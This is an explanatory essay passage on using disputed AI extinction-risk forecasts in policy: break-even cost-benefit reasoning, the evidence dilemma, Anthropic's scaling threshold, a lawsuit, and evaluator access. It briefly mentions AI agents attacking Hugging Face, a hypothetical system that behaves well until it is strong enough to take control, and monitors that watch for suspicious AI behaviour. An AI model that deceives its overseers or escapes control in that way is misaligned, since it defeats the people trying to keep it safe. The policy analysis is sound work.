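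Recht's point matters more for what readers can conclude from the record. Forecasters who have predicted companies' plans well should also be able to predict their other plans, such as automating AI research, but their success is much weaker evidence that they can predict a loss of control, which no company has planned.

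## Using a disputed forecast in policy

A government that distrusts every published estimate of extinction risk still has to decide what to spend on AI safety and which systems to allow. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise or as a guide for companies, but they object when a government uses one to restrict people, because officials owe the public an explanation that the forecaster hasn't given them. A ban on publishing powerful models for anyone to download, for example, would fall hardest on people who may reasonably reject the forecast behind it.

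The essay advises governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high, which is a harder test to pass. Fixing security flaws in hospital software is worthwhile whatever happens with AI, because human criminals already attack hospitals, but it might do very little against a superintelligence.

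In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor build on this advice by favouring resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They would rather put defences where attacks land than rely on AI models to refuse harmful requests. An email filter, for instance, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. They also oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a failure at one of them would then affect everyone.

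People who are much more worried about AI also favour resilience. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) expect existing safeguards to miss some incidents, and suggest strengthening critical infrastructure and building institutions that can respond to new threats. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations provided guidance. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, supports slowing AI down, while its contributors also included Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

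But how well resilience works depends on which forecast is right. It works best if harm comes in stages that people survive and learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society slowly, which fits this approach. Someone who expects a takeoff lasting months, followed by extinction, has no reason to think there will be time to recover. They could support every resilience measure and still think the programme inadequate.

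### When a measure pays for itself

Cost-benefit analysis offers a way to compare measures without first agreeing on the risk. Suppose there is a probability p of losing an amount L, and a measure that costs C would remove a fraction r of that risk. The expected loss is pL, and the measure reduces it by rpL. It pays for itself when rpL is greater than C, or:

p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. A minister only needs to know whether p is above or below it. The table covers two possible losses and three measures, whose costs and effects are invented. The first loss is a $10 trillion disaster. The second is the death of all 8 billion people, which comes to $80,000 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million, close to the figure American regulators use.

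| Measure | C | r | Break-even p, $10 trillion disaster | Break-even p, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors inside AI companies | $200 million | 1% | 0.2% | 1 in 4 million |
| Securing power grids and hospitals | $20 billion | 5% | 4% | 1 in 200,000 |
| One-year pause in training the largest models | $1 trillion | 20% | 50% | 1 in 16,000 |

For the $10 trillion disaster, the estimated probability affects which measures are worthwhile. A minister who puts it at 1% would pay for the inspectors and reject the other two measures. The estimate hardly matters for extinction, because even the median superforecaster's figure in the 2022 tournament, about 1 in 260, justifies every measure in the table many times over. A probability of 1 in 6,700, roughly the level that Narayanan and Kapoor would call techno-optimist, is still enough to justify the pause.

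L has no upper limit. If it includes a thousand times as many people, counting those who might otherwise be born in the future, the pause is worthwhile at a catastrophe probability as low as 1 in 16 million. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice. They add that the problem also arises with finite stakes, since a 1% risk to billions of lives would already justify stopping AI development. They would leave the probability out of the calculation until someone can justify it.

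People who fear extinction can reply that Pascal's wager is about minute probabilities, and their estimates aren't minute. This reply is good but incomplete. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society, but they dispute whether anyone has grounds for the 10%, so calling the risk large doesn't answer them.

Another approach is to count the lives a pause could lose as well as those it could save. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), but he also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A slowdown could delay those cures. About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year pause delayed treatments that would have saved a tenth of them, 6 million more people would die, a loss of $60 trillion at the same $10 million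 per life. The break-even probability for the pause would then rise from 1 in 16,000 to about 0.4%, which is almost exactly the superforecasters' median and well below the AI experts' 3%. The match is a coincidence because the inputs are invented, but the exercise shows that a huge L seemed to justify anything because the table counted deaths from AI but only the monetary cost of the pause.

The fraction r is as open to doubt as p. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If they are right, r is negative, so a pause is never worthwhile, however likely the disaster is, and raising L makes it look worse. When the stakes are this high, whether a policy helps or harms matters more than whether the risk is 1% or 10%, and nobody has measured the effect of a pause.

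Another reader of their essay pointed out that p(doom) often isn't the probability this calculation needs. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is lower if we count the likelihood that people would divert it, but a government would obviously be wrong to cancel its plans to divert asteroids because of that lower figure. Similarly, someone may give a low p(doom) because they expect governments to act. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, since companies work on controlling AI anyway to sell it, and there is no clear baseline without safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

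Forecasters can largely avoid this problem by giving two probabilities of catastrophe, one with a particular measure in place and one without it. The difference between them is rp, so the policymaker only has to multiply it by L and compare the result with C. A forecaster who can't say how the two probabilities differ can't help much with that decision, even if their p(doom) is correct.

### The cost of waiting

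The usual argument for acting on weak forecasts is that good evidence may come too late. AI changes quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects. Policymakers may adopt measures that don't work or do harm if they act too early, but they may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and recommend no particular policy. They say the evidence is now strong for some risks, such as AI-generated media, but for risks from future abilities it still comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

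Their own report, published in February 2026, illustrates the delay, since it covers research published before December 2025. It stated that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't refute this, because people stopped the agents, but an official who consulted the report that autumn would have found nothing about the most relevant incident so far. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, the time horizons of leading systems grow about sevenfold in the year between editions.

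Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile only if useful evidence will arrive in time to act on it. It probably will for AI-assisted hacking, because small attacks come before large ones, but it might not for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control. That possibility is the best case for acting early, though a sceptic can fairly object that a danger defined by the absence of warning signs could be used to justify any policy at any time.

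A bad law is also easier to undo than an extinction, which is permanent, because Parliament can repeal the law. In practice, though, bad laws often last for decades, which is why Bengio and colleagues warn about "entrenching" measures that don't work. An expiry date helps with that. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which quotes an earlier statement of the dilemma, adds that governments can gather evidence and change companies' incentives at the same time, for example by encouraging insurance so that companies bear more of the cost of the harm they cause.

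### When more evidence doesn't settle the argument

All this assumes that better evidence would bring people closer to agreement. Recht cites two scholars of science and politics who doubt it. Sheila Jasanoff calls formal risk assessments, cost-benefit analyses and forecasts "technologies of hubris", which promise control over uncertainty by putting numbers on it. The break-even calculation is one of them, since it adds up losses regardless of who bears them and counts a developer's lost freedom, a patient's delayed treatment and a stranger's death in the same unit. In her 2003 essay *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff argues that officials should also ask who framed the problem, who is vulnerable, and who gains and loses.

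Recht summarizes Daniel Sarewitz as arguing that two scientists who are motivated to disagree will agree only on the need for more experiments, while the people with power decide. Sarewitz's 2004 paper *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* concludes that people should first argue out their conflicting values in politics, and that science can help only after that.

METR's study of Anthropic fits this description well, since it started a new argument about the cause of the speed-up. But other disputes have ended. Few people still argue about whether language models can do arithmetic, and after July 2026 it became hard to maintain that AI agents can't pursue a goal for days. Evidence has done more to settle disputes about AI's capabilities than disputes about how to respond to them.

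Sarewitz would predict roughly this, because the second kind involves values. Two people could agree on a 3% risk of extinction and still disagree about a pause because one of them has a disease that AI might cure, and no experiment would resolve that disagreement. Recht directs the argument at people who warn of catastrophe, but it also applies to opponents of regulation who ask for more research first, because if research never ends the dispute, asking for more of it amounts to choosing the status quo.

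### Decisions that already rest on forecasts

In November 2026 Anthropic acted on a forecast under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic meets the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research when AI capabilities improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the policy's wording is "observe or expect", so it applies even if Anthropic only expects such a doubling.

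On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market flotation that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had said in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model.

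A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores show research has sped up only after it has produced a better model. Anthropic admitted in an earlier amendment that it had failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. Even the observed figures were uncertain. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold in July, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

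Outsiders can't check the forecast, however. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it stopped METR from publishing material that included its forecasts for those models. Companies also list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Anthropic's planned measures at the threshold are fairly modest. They include recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and reporting on risks with outside review. Measures this modest can be worth taking even when the probability of harm is low, so a weak forecast can be enough to justify them.

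Withholding a product costs a company more. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company may make that choice on its own judgement because the lost sales are its own. Forcing its competitors to do the same would require the public justification that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

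On 12 November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI business of SpaceX in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, among the practices the nonprofits call unlawful. No court had ruled and no company had filed a response by the next day.

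The nonprofits suing AI companies support their case with documented cyberattacks by AI systems and with the companies' own warnings. One example of such a warning in Swenson (2026), *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, is Amodei's statement in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". A warning like this can show that a company knew about a danger but not how large the danger is, and "really, really badly" could mean many things short of extinction. The cyberattacks are much firmer evidence, and a judge could act on them without taking a view on extinction. Another drawback of using the warnings in court is that lawyers may advise executives to stop giving them.

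### Evidence outsiders could check

Both the threshold decision and the lawsuit depend on the judgement of people inside AI companies. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most information about AI's risks has come from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. Anthropic's risk reports make more of this information public, but GovAI observes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports still depend largely on self-reporting.

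*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation. Three concern evidence: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's. The other two are a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and slower frontier development generally. Permanent evaluators would have a big advantage over METR, whose visit lasted eleven weeks, because they could see a forecast when the company made it and watch what happened next. They would also need protection from dismissal by the company they inspect, and some independence from the people they see every day.

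An evaluator's access is of limited use if the company can then remove the findings. At Anthropic, METR could disclose which redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but not how much the hidden evidence should persuade them, particularly as METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. A stricter rule could require the evaluator to state what it would have concluded from the public evidence alone. Redactions could also expire after a year or two, since commercial secrets in AI go out of date quickly.

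Incident reporting would help with the middle of the chain, where evidence about misbehaving AI is patchy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of what AI researchers around the world agree on, asks governments to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for leading developers. The public learned of the July attack because Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it. A duty to report would also cover attacks that fail or that no victim notices. Companies should also have to report how many tasks their agents ran, because ten break-ins in a thousand runs call for a very different response from ten in a billion.

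Finally, forecasters could register their predictions in advance, with the exact question, deadline, probability and assumptions. They could do this even if the forecasts had to stay secret at first. For example, Anthropic could give METR a sealed copy of its forecasts for future models, and METR could publish each one after the model's release. People could then judge whether the expectation behind the November decision was accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of this kind about AI's abilities and economic effects if forecasters explain their methods.

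Registering a question fixes its wording but doesn't make it important. On the forecasting site Metaculus, over 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A more useful register would include predictions about behaviour, such as whether AI agents will try to gain extra access even when their tasks are solvable. It would also need dated predictions from sceptics.
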